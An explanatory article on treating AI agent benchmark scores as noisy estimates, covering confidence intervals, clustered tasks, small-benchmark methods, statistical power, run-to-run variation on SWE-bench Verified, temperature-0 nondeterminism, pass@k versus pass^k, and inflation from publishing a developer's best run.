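# Benchmark scores as noisy measurements of what AI agents can do

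## What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. An agent is a language model plus a harness, the software that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. The harness determines what the model sees, which commands it can issue and when the work ends. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, usually in a table with one percentage per agent, and other people use those percentages to choose between agents.

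SWE-bench Verified, a typical benchmark, has 500 programming tasks, each based on a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python repositories. The harness gives the agent a copy of the code and the text of the issue. The agent then reads files, edits them and runs commands. When it finishes, grading software applies its changes and runs a set of tests. The attempt passes if the tests pass. A run is one attempt at each task, so if 400 attempts pass, the reported score is 80 percent.

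The 80 percent score is an exact record of that run. But nearly all readers of the table want to know how often the agent would succeed at this kind of work, and for that purpose the score is an estimate with some error.

Most current work on the size of that error starts from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar tasks. The agent's average over the whole population is the thing to estimate. Miller then splits the result on any one task into two parts:

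s = x + ε

Here x is the agent's chance of passing that task and ε is the luck of the particular attempt. An agent with a 70 percent chance scores either 1 or 0, so ε is either +0.3 or −0.7. Over many attempts, ε averages to zero.

### Noise and systematic error

The ε in Miller's equation produces run-to-run noise, so the same agent can get different scores on the same tasks. In Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), for example, one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1 across five tasks. A single task, on which it was 0.3 ahead, more than accounted for the lead. When Jarmak then ran both configurations three times, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the two tied on that task in every repeat.

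Task-sampling noise arises because some tasks suit an agent better than others, so a benchmark that had drawn different tasks of the same kind would have produced a different score. Rerunning the agent does not reduce this noise, because every rerun uses the same tasks. Which of the two kinds of noise matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of questions, and task-sampling noise affects only claims about the wider population.

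*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) reports both task-sampling error and run-to-run noise for seven models, each run five times on 100 programming tasks that engineers had written for the purpose. The 95 percent margins were 3.3 to 5.5 points either way for task sampling and 0.4 to 1.9 points for run-to-run noise. The paper concludes that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is right for its table of five-run averages. A single run varies about 2.2 times as much as such an average (the square root of five), so its run-to-run margins would be roughly 0.9 to 4.2 points, and the upper end of that range is large enough to matter.

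Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction on every run. Suppose a benchmark's tests reject correct solutions on one task in twenty. An agent that solves every task will score 95 percent on every run, so the spread of the results can't reveal the fault, and someone has to inspect the tasks to find it. Vrdoljak and colleagues recount that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 after its auditors examined 138 tasks and found material problems in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4 percent of them.

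The rules for running a benchmark can have the same effect. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that hit the limit on steps or output length, which happened 27 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 times for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If runs that hit the limit tend to be runs that were going badly, this rule slightly raises the score every time, and more data only gives a more precise estimate of the raised score.

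### The standard error

The random part has a simple formula. A single pass-or-fail result with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). The average of N independent results has that variance divided by N. The standard error is the square root, and it measures the typical distance between the estimate and the value it would settle on with unlimited data:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Nobody knows the true p, so we use the observed score to estimate the standard error. For a score of 80 percent on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points.

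By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, and 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Here that is 3.5 points, which gives 76.5 to 83.5 percent. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of N, halving the interval's width requires four times as many tasks.

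When each task gets one attempt, this standard error includes both kinds of noise. Miller shows how to separate them. Suppose an agent's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks. The variance of a single result is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between tasks and 1/6 from chance variation between attempts at the same task. Averaging K attempts at each task divides only the 1/6 by K. Two attempts per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but extra attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds. On a 500-task benchmark, the standard error would be 2.2 percentage points with one attempt per task, and more attempts could not reduce it below 1.3.

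When an agent is run five times on the same 500 tasks, Miller recommends averaging the five attempts at each task and then computing the standard error from the 500 averages. Putting N = 2,500 into the formula instead gives a standard error of 0.8 points, which is too small because it treats five attempts at one task as five separate tasks.

Miller also warns against removing run-to-run noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each next word or word fragment. Consider an idealised true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions, from one third to one. Its average score is 67 percent. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, and the average rises to 75 percent. The run-to-run noise is gone, but the score now measures the model at a different setting. If people will use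 the agent at the original temperature, the score has a systematic error in place of the random one.

### What a 95 percent interval means

The 95 percent describes the method. If many evaluators each drew 500 tasks from the same population, ran the same agent and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the agent's true average. Any single interval either contains it or does not. A Bayesian credible interval has the more natural interpretation, that the true value has a 95 percent probability of lying between 76.5 and 83.5, but it requires an explicit assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, considers the difference largely irrelevant to practical decisions because the two kinds of interval usually converge on large datasets. That seems fair for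 a 500-task benchmark with no strong prior evidence about the agent.

Other misreadings do more harm. One is to treat the interval as a forecast of the next score. If a second evaluator drew 500 fresh tasks, that score would have its own 1.8 points of error in addition to the original's, so it would fall inside the first interval only about 83 percent of the time. Another is to assume that the interval accounts for systematic error. Broken tests shift the whole interval but barely change its width. The interval is also two-sided, so a decision that depends only on whether the score exceeds a threshold calls for a one-sided bound.

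Arawjo observes that when AI companies draw error bars, they mostly show one standard error either way rather than a 95 percent interval. Such a bar covers the true value about 68 percent of the time, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to do so. For the 80 percent score, it would run from 78.2 to 81.8. Arawjo suggests that readers double the bar to get roughly a 95 percent interval.

Even with proper 95 percent intervals, checking whether they overlap can give the wrong answer about whether two agents differ. Suppose two agents score 80 and 85 percent, each on its own 500 tasks. Their intervals, 76.5 to 83.5 and 81.9 to 88.1, overlap. But the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 2.4 points. Adding the two standard errors would give 3.4 points, which is too large because both estimates are unlikely to be off by their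 full amounts in opposite directions. The 95 percent interval for the difference is therefore 0.3 to 9.7 points, which excludes zero. When two intervals of equal width only just touch, the evidence of a difference is already strong, because a gap that large would occur only about 6 times in 1,000 if the agents were equal.

When both agents attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison of their results on each task can usually detect even smaller differences. In the ExpertCrowd-SWE table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5 with a margin of 3.7, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0 with a margin of 4.3. Their intervals overlap, but the paired interval for the difference, 1.6 to 10.5 points, excludes zero.

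### Tasks that share a source

The formula √(p(1 − p)/N) assumes that tasks are independent, but benchmark tasks often come in groups. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks from only 12 repositories. An agent's results on tasks from the same repository tend to be correlated, because the tasks share conventions and a test setup that the agent may handle well or misunderstand. Another task from a repository already in the benchmark therefore adds less information than a task from a new one, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

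Miller's correction, which comes from the social sciences, adds a term for how strongly results within a group are correlated. The term is zero if the results are unrelated, and if they always agree, each group counts as a single observation. Miller computed standard errors with and without the correction for Anthropic models on three question-answering benchmarks. On RACE-H, a reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only a tenth. On MGSM, which puts the same mathematics questions in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On DROP, another reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

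A formula from survey statistics makes the cause easier to see. With m tasks from each source, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is, roughly, the share of the variation in results that lies between sources instead of within them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ on two very different benchmarks.

GSM-Symbolic consists of school math problems, with many variants of each template. Its ρ was about 0.74, since a model that can solve one variant can generally solve the rest. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much one small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each set had one variant from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had 10 variants from each of 10 templates. The ordinary 95 percent interval stayed about equally wide throughout, and in the sets with 10 templates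 it contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the public results of 129 submitted agents and found a typical ρ of only 0.034, much of it because some repositories have harder tasks. Even so, scores on 40 tasks had a standard deviation of 9.0 points when the tasks came from just two repositories, compared with 7.1 points when Qiu drew them at random. Qiu estimated that 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise a score as 26 random ones.

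Even a ρ of 0.034 matters here because its effect grows with the number of tasks per repository, which averages 42 on the full benchmark. The variance increases about 2.4-fold, the standard error for our 80 percent score rises from 1.8 to about 2.8 points, and the interval widens to roughly 74.6 to 85.4. This is a rough estimate that treats the repositories as equal in size, and their actual inequality would widen the interval further. It also applies only to a claim about Python repositories in general. For a claim about these 12 alone, the choice of repositories is not a source of error.

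Miller's correction needs a fair number of groups. Qiu tested a similar method, which resamples whole sources from the evaluated set. Its 95 percent intervals covered the true score 85 percent of the time with ten templates, 53 percent with two repositories and never with one, since tasks from a single repository contain no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead took ρ from other agents' earlier results on the same benchmark and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage on SWE-bench Verified back to 94 or 95 percent.

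The way sources are chosen can also bias a score. When Qiu picked repositories with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each held, the average was 3 to 4 points below the full-benchmark score, and averaging more such draws would not have removed the gap.

### Benchmarks with few tasks

Agent tasks are expensive to write and run, so many agent benchmarks have a hundred tasks or fewer. The normal approximation behind the "1.96 standard errors" recipe is less accurate with fewer tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured this effect in *Position*.

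The study used simulated data because the true success rate is known only in simulation. It drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, then generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), for a total of 80,000 sets. It computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. At 100 tasks, the 95 percent intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5 percent of the time, and coverage was worse at smaller sizes. The bootstrap, a common alternative that estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also produced intervals that contained the true rate too rarely.

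The recipe also produces absurd results. An agent that passes every task has an observed p of 1, so its standard error is zero and its interval has no width, even though passing ten tasks, for example, doesn't prove that it can never fail. For scores near the top of the scale, the interval extends past 100 percent. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems on a real tool-use benchmark of 20 tasks.

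They recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, turns the problem round. The usual recipe computes one standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method goes through the possible true rates and keeps each one for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that this true rate would imply. The answer is the solution of a quadratic equation, with z = 1.96 and p the observed score:

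centre = (p + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

half-width = (z/2N) × √(4Np(1 − p) + z²) / (1 + z²/N)

If an agent passes 9 tasks out of 10, the usual formula gives an interval of 71.4 to 108.6 percent. In Wilson's formula the centre is 1.092/1.384, or 78.9 percent, and the half-width is 19.3 points, so the interval runs from 59.6 to 98.2 percent. The centre moves from 90 towards 50, and the interval extends much further below the observed score than above it. This is sensible because an agent with a true rate of 65 percent could plausibly get 9 out of 10 by chance. For a score of 10 out of 10, Wilson's interval is 72.2 to 100 percent.

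The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every success rate is equally plausible and then updates on the results. For 9 successes out of 10, it runs from 58.7 to 97.7 percent, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The simulation may favor this method because the true rates came from the same even spread that the method assumes. But when Bowyer and colleagues tried true rates bunched near the top and near the bottom, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation, and often did better.

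None of this contradicts Miller, whose method is meant for large numbers of questions. For 400 passes out of 500, Wilson's interval is 76.3% to 83.3% and Miller's is 76.5% to 83.5%, a difference too small to affect a decision. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size at which Miller's method becomes safe. They argue for always using the better methods, since these take only a line or two of code and are no worse on large benchmarks. For a simple pass rate, that argument seems sound. Their title gives the problem range as fewer than a few hundred results, which includes many agent benchmarks.

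### Power and the rule of sixteen

A confidence interval describes a measurement already made. Before running a benchmark, it helps to know what size of difference between agents it could detect. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. By convention, researchers aim for 80 percent power and use a two-sided test with a 5 percent chance of detecting a difference when the agents are equal.

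For those two settings Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered a rule simple enough to memorise. Each of the two groups needs about

n = 16 × s² / d²

observations, where s² is the variance of one observation and d is the difference to detect.

The 16 comes from two numbers from the normal distribution, 1.96 and 0.84, as Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* explains. The difference between two averages of n observations has a standard error of s√(2/n), and an observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. The observed difference falls short of the true one about half the time, so a true difference of 1.96 standard errors would give a power of only 50 percent. Raising the power to 80 percent takes another 0.84 standard errors. The true difference d must therefore equal 2.8 × s√(2/n), and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or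 15.7, times s²/d².

An observation can be a task or a whole run, depending on the question. If the observations are tasks and the agents pass about 80 percent of them, s² is about 0.16. Detecting a 5-point lead then takes 16 × 0.16/0.05², or 1,024 tasks for each agent. The same rule implies that the smallest lead a benchmark can reliably detect is four times the standard error of one score.

| Tasks per agent | Standard error at 80 percent | 95 percent interval | Lead detected with 80 percent power |
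|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72.2 to 87.8 | 16 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 76.5 to 83.5 | 7.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5 to 82.5 | 5.1 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 78.2 to 81.8 | 3.6 points |

These figures assume one attempt per task, unrelated tasks and no pairing. Pairing usually improves them and clustering makes them worse.

For repeated runs, s is the standard deviation of the score across runs on a fixed set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses 1.5 points as a mid-range value for coding agents. To detect a 2-point difference, the rule gives 16 × 2.25/4, or 9 runs of each agent, which matches the number the paper reports. A 1-point difference would take 36. Raising the power from 80 to 95 percent would take 15 runs of each agent for the 2-point difference. These runs support a claim only about the tasks in the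 benchmark, because repeating runs does not reduce task-sampling noise.

A comparison with too little statistical power misses most real differences, and people then read the nonsignificant result as a tie. Jarmak insists that insufficient resolution is not evidence of equality. The differences that do reach significance are likely to be overestimates. On 100 tasks, with both agents scoring around 80 percent, an unpaired lead has to exceed about 11 points to be significant. If the true lead is 5 points, any significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least a factor of two.

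Tasks and repeated attempts can partly substitute for each other, and Miller gives a version of the rule that includes both. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. The smallest difference the comparison can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one attempt per question, 7.5 with ten, and, under the same assumptions, 6.6 with unlimited attempts. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 3,900 questions with one attempt at each, or about 970 with unlimited attempts.

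## Ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified

The 1.5-point standard deviation in the planning example comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. They ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and measured how much the scores varied.

SWE-bench Verified is a filtered version of the older benchmark SWE-bench. Its tasks are issues that human developers had already fixed, and every fix came with tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes after the fix, so it checks whether the agent resolved the issue. The second passes both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the agent broke anything else. The agent must pass both groups without seeing them. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had 93 Python developers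 review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and dropped any task if even one reviewer found a serious flaw. That removed 68 percent of the tasks. Flawed tests that survived the screening are a systematic error, so they explain little of the difference between runs.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested three open-weight models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training as a coding agent, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. The researchers ran each model in two harnesses. They wrote the first, nano-agent, themselves and kept it minimal. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features and was used in DeepSWE-preview's training. They ran each model in each harness at the temperature the model's developers recommend and again at temperature 0. With ten runs of 500 tasks for each of these 12 configurations, they collected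 60,000 attempts.

| Model | Harness | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 61.8 to 65.0 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 60.6 to 66.6 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 28.8 to 32.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 18.2 to 21.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 31.6 to 37.0 |
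| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 17.0 to 21.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4 to 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8 to 25.2 |

Across all 12 configurations, the gap between the lowest and highest run was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. The standard deviation is more useful for other experiments because the gap tends to grow with the number of runs. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a typical gap of about 4.6 points. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. An estimate of 1.5 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.0 to 2.7.

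### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

At temperature 0 a model always chooses the token (a word or word fragment) that it ranks highest, so in theory ten runs should be identical. In the experiment, temperature 0 did not reduce the noise for any of the six model-harness pairs. The standard deviation was higher for four of them, though each increase is small enough to be due to chance.

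At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. Miller warned that temperature 0 could replace random error with systematic error, and here an evaluator would have had both kinds of error. SWE-bench's leaderboard for comparing models in a common harness used temperature 0 in its 1.x releases, where models allowed it, and has left the temperature unset since release 2.

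The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format that many models run in. Near 1, the format can represent 1.0 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1.0 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1.0, because the result rounds back down after each addition.

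A model performs enormous numbers of such additions for every token. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software on the graphics chips splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The order of the additions therefore depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers at different times. Horace He made the case for this explanation in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had believed the usual account, in which parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but found He's argument convincing.

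The differences are tiny and usually leave the top-ranked token unchanged, but they can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "have" a probability of 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. On another hardware setup, "know" was ahead. They ran models at temperature 0 on 12 setups that differed in the type and number of chips and in batch size. For one small reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation of the score was 9 points on AIME'24, a 30-problem mathematics contest, and 1.0 point on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, it fell to zero on the contest and 0.1 points on the larger set.

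Exact repetition is possible, but it slows the server. Thinking Machines wrote software that adds in the same order at every batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it gave identical output in 1,000 repeats but reduced the server's throughput by about 62 percent, and a later version narrowed that loss to about 34 percent. Gond and colleagues found that when a single request in a batch of 11 needs repeatable output, the whole batch slows from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their alternative checks tokens after they are generated and redoes those that differ. As of August 2026, *CoRun* (2026) still describes the standard versions of vLLM and SGLang, two common serving programs, as giving output that can depend on the batch.

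Repeatability should not be a goal in itself, though. A perfectly repeatable agent's score still includes the luck of one particular path through each task, and a trivial change to the prompt would produce another path and another score. Fixing the path helps with debugging and lets others check a result, but it prevents the evaluator from seeing the noise. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a normal temperature for evaluators who can do several runs, and 32-bit arithmetic for those who can do only one run at temperature 0.

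An agent's runs also vary because of the computer it works on. Commands time out on a busy machine, and a test program that prints its running time gives the model different text on every run. Anthropic lists cluster health and network bandwidth among the things that can influence a score.

Once two attempts differ by a single token, they diverge further because each continues from its own text. Gond and colleagues gave a model requests one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched immediately after it. In the SWE-bench experiment, the first difference came early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, its median position was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, both within the first 1 percent of the attempt.

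Bjarnason and colleagues compared two attempts by Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, to solve one of the tasks in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class divides a long list into pages, and the task was to add a way to loop over the pages directly. The model's reasoning was identical in both attempts for the first 93 tokens. At token 94 it diverged, and the model planned to search for the Paginator class in one attempt and to check the Django source code in the other. In the first attempt, it then searched inside a single file whose location it had assumed, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code, found the right place and passed.

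Most divergences do not end as this example did. Nearly every pair of attempts diverges, but on many tasks both attempts reach the same result.

### From task probabilities to the noise in a score

The size of the noise follows from how often the result changes. For one attempt at a task with success probability p, the variance p(1 − p) is zero when the agent always passes or always fails and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at even odds. If luck on one task has no connection with luck on another, the score of a whole run over N tasks has

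standard deviation between runs = √(mean of p(1 − p)) / √N

where the mean is over the tasks. The formula also works in reverse. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies a mean p(1 − p) of 0.015² × 500, or about 0.11. That is what a benchmark would give if the agent had a 13 or 87 percent chance on every task. It is also what it would give if 45 percent of the tasks were coin flips and the rest were certain one way or the other.

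For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the ordinary standard error for a score of 34.4 percent on 500 tasks is 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across its ten runs was only 1.5 points. The standard error is larger because it also includes task-sampling noise, which repeated runs on the same tasks don't measure. Task sampling and run-to-run variation each contribute about half of the variance.

Two runs are enough for a good estimate of run-to-run noise if the evaluator keeps the result of each task. If a model passes a task with probability p, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of tasks whose results change between runs estimates the mean p(1 − p). *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development tasks, tested one model with and without a simulated user who steps in only after a first attempt has failed, so the first attempts should have been alike. Even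 at temperature 0, 113 of 980 first attempts changed between pass and fail. Half of that 11.5 percent is 0.058, which would mean a standard deviation of 1.1 points on a 500-task benchmark. A second model's results changed on 12.7 percent of its tasks.

The number of tasks on which two runs disagree gives a far better estimate of the standard deviation than the two total scores do. With a mean p(1 − p) of 0.11, two runs of 500 tasks would disagree on about 112 tasks, give or take 9, which is enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 4 percent. This estimate assumes that tasks vary independently, which may not hold. In one *WatchPoint* project, the score fell from 30 percent to zero between runs. If a project's tasks tend to rise and fall together, total scores vary more than the estimate implies.

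The noise is also uneven across tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model five times on 32 scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and passed some runs and failed others on the remaining 16.

The models in the SWE-bench experiment are weak by current standards, so its numbers may not carry over to stronger agents. The mean of p(1 − p) cannot exceed the value for the average score, so an agent that scores 95 percent on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of at most 1.0 point. Strong agents' scores on an easy benchmark are therefore less noisy, but the gaps between them are smaller too. The noise persists on harder or smaller benchmarks. Over three runs on the 32 web applications of *EvoWeb* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 in its grade, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025. The last two were 0.001 apart in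 the main results, which is too small a gap to rank them. Jarmak cautions against treating the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points as a universal constant and advises evaluators to measure the spread of their own setup.

### pass@k and pass^k

The average chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@1, does not show how that chance varies across tasks. An agent that scores 34 percent might solve the same third of the tasks every time or have a one-in-three chance on each task. Two other measures distinguish these cases. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over tasks.

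Suppose an agent makes m attempts at a task and c of them pass. The estimators consider every possible way of picking k of the m attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes. The benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. If an agent passes a task 7 times out of 10, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 21 of them contain only successes, so pass^5 is 8.3 percent. pass@5 is 100 percent, since with only three failures, any five attempts include at least one success. Raising the observed 70 percent to the fifth power would give 16.8 percent for pass^5, but this method gives results that are too high on average because a fifth power magnifies overestimates of the success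 rate more than underestimates.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. If the agent had the same 34.4 percent chance of solving every task, pass@5 would be 88 percent and pass^5 would be about 0.5 percent (0.344⁵). The actual figures are much closer together, so the agent must solve some tasks almost every time and others rarely or never.

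The agent's chance of success must differ widely between tasks, as a crude model shows. Suppose the agent always solves 15 percent of the tasks, never solves 46 percent and has a 50 percent chance of solving each of the other 39 percent. Its pass@1 would be 34.5 percent, its pass@5 52.8 percent and its pass^5 16.2 percent, and its score would have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points between runs. All four numbers are close to the real ones. The true probabilities surely vary more smoothly, but the model shows that the spread between runs and the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 both come from the tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

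Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5 percent, a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent. Newer models still show large gaps between pass@k and pass^k. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on a wider range of work with three attempts per task, pass^3 scores were a third to a half of pass@3 scores.

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on what an agent can do. It is also optimistic in practice, because someone has to recognise the successful attempt. The benchmark identifies it with tests that the agent never sees, but a developer with five candidate fixes and no such tests may not be able to tell which one works.

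### How many runs, and at what cost

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A 2-point gain measured with one run before a change and one run after is therefore weak evidence that the change helped. For this standard deviation, the rule of sixteen gave 9 runs for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain, but these counts depend heavily on the noise in the setup. Across the range of standard deviations in the experiment, a 1-point gain would take between 8 and 51 runs.

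Bjarnason and colleagues concede that the expense of repeated runs is a real problem for academic groups. Their own runs of Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview took about 3,500 GPU hours, or 44 hours per run. SWE-bench's developers reported in August 2025 that an agent combining two commercial models, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, cost around 30 cents per task. At that price, a run of 500 tasks costs $150, so nine runs of each of two agents would cost $2,700, and 36 runs of each would cost $10,800.

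A company about to release a model or choose one for thousands of engineers can justify spending $2,700 to avoid a mistake. A student comparing twenty variants of a harness may not be able to afford the expense. A single run is still imprecise, so a smaller budget is a reason to make smaller claims. A group that can afford three runs can report their average, whose standard deviation is about 0.9 points instead of 1.5 for a single run, and avoid drawing conclusions from a 1-point gain.

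Developers can also spend less on evaluation. *DeltaSelect* (2026) compares a baseline with a modified agent on a fixed selection of a benchmark's tasks. Tasks that both agents always pass or always fail cost money to run but don't help compare the two. However, the result is useful only for comparing those two agents. Many developers can evidently afford five attempts at each task, since the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, requires at least that many.

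### Reporting the best run

Repeated runs can also make a score a worse estimate if the developer publishes only the highest. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that inflates the score by 2.3 points. In the eight rows of the table above, the best run beat the mean by 1.0 to 2.9 points, or about 1.5 standard deviations on average, which is close to the theoretical value. If two developers have equally good agents, and one publishes the best of ten runs while the other publishes a single run, the first will score higher ten times in eleven.

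Picking the best of more runs inflates the score more, though each extra run adds less. On average, the best of two runs is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of fifty 2.25. A team can make the same error unintentionally by trying ten equally good harness settings and keeping the one that scores highest.

The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that rates models using people's votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies had tested many private versions of a model there and published the rating of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

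Singh and colleagues prove that whenever ratings contain some noise, the best of several versions has a higher expected rating than a single submission. The size of the gain is less clear. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena seems right to object, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that the simulated gain depends on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily.

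The real experiment is better evidence. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, and a 17-point gap corresponds to winning only about 52 percent of votes. But a developer who can choose the higher of two ratings benefits from that noise, and in this case the choice would have moved the model ahead of four others.

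LMArena estimates the inflation at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The intervals in the Cohere experiment were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With an error that large, the best of 27 identical versions would be rated about 22 points too high when the developer chose it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many votes each version has received when the developer chooses.

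The operators also argue that versions of a model often differ in quality, so choosing a better one is a real improvement. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, and their scores were 38 points apart, more than noise alone would usually produce. The operators' other argument is that the inflation fades as new votes arrive after a release. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. That helps, but if 3,000 earlier votes stay in the calculation, about three fifths of the inflation remains after 2,000 new ones.

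The operators had stressed in an earlier reply that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that this doesn't address the main complaint, because the company can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

SWE-bench Verified collects no new votes that would correct a lucky run's score, so the score stays in the table. A developer can get the same correction by choosing a configuration based on one set of runs, then running it again and publishing the average of only the new runs.

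## How large a lead shows that one model is better

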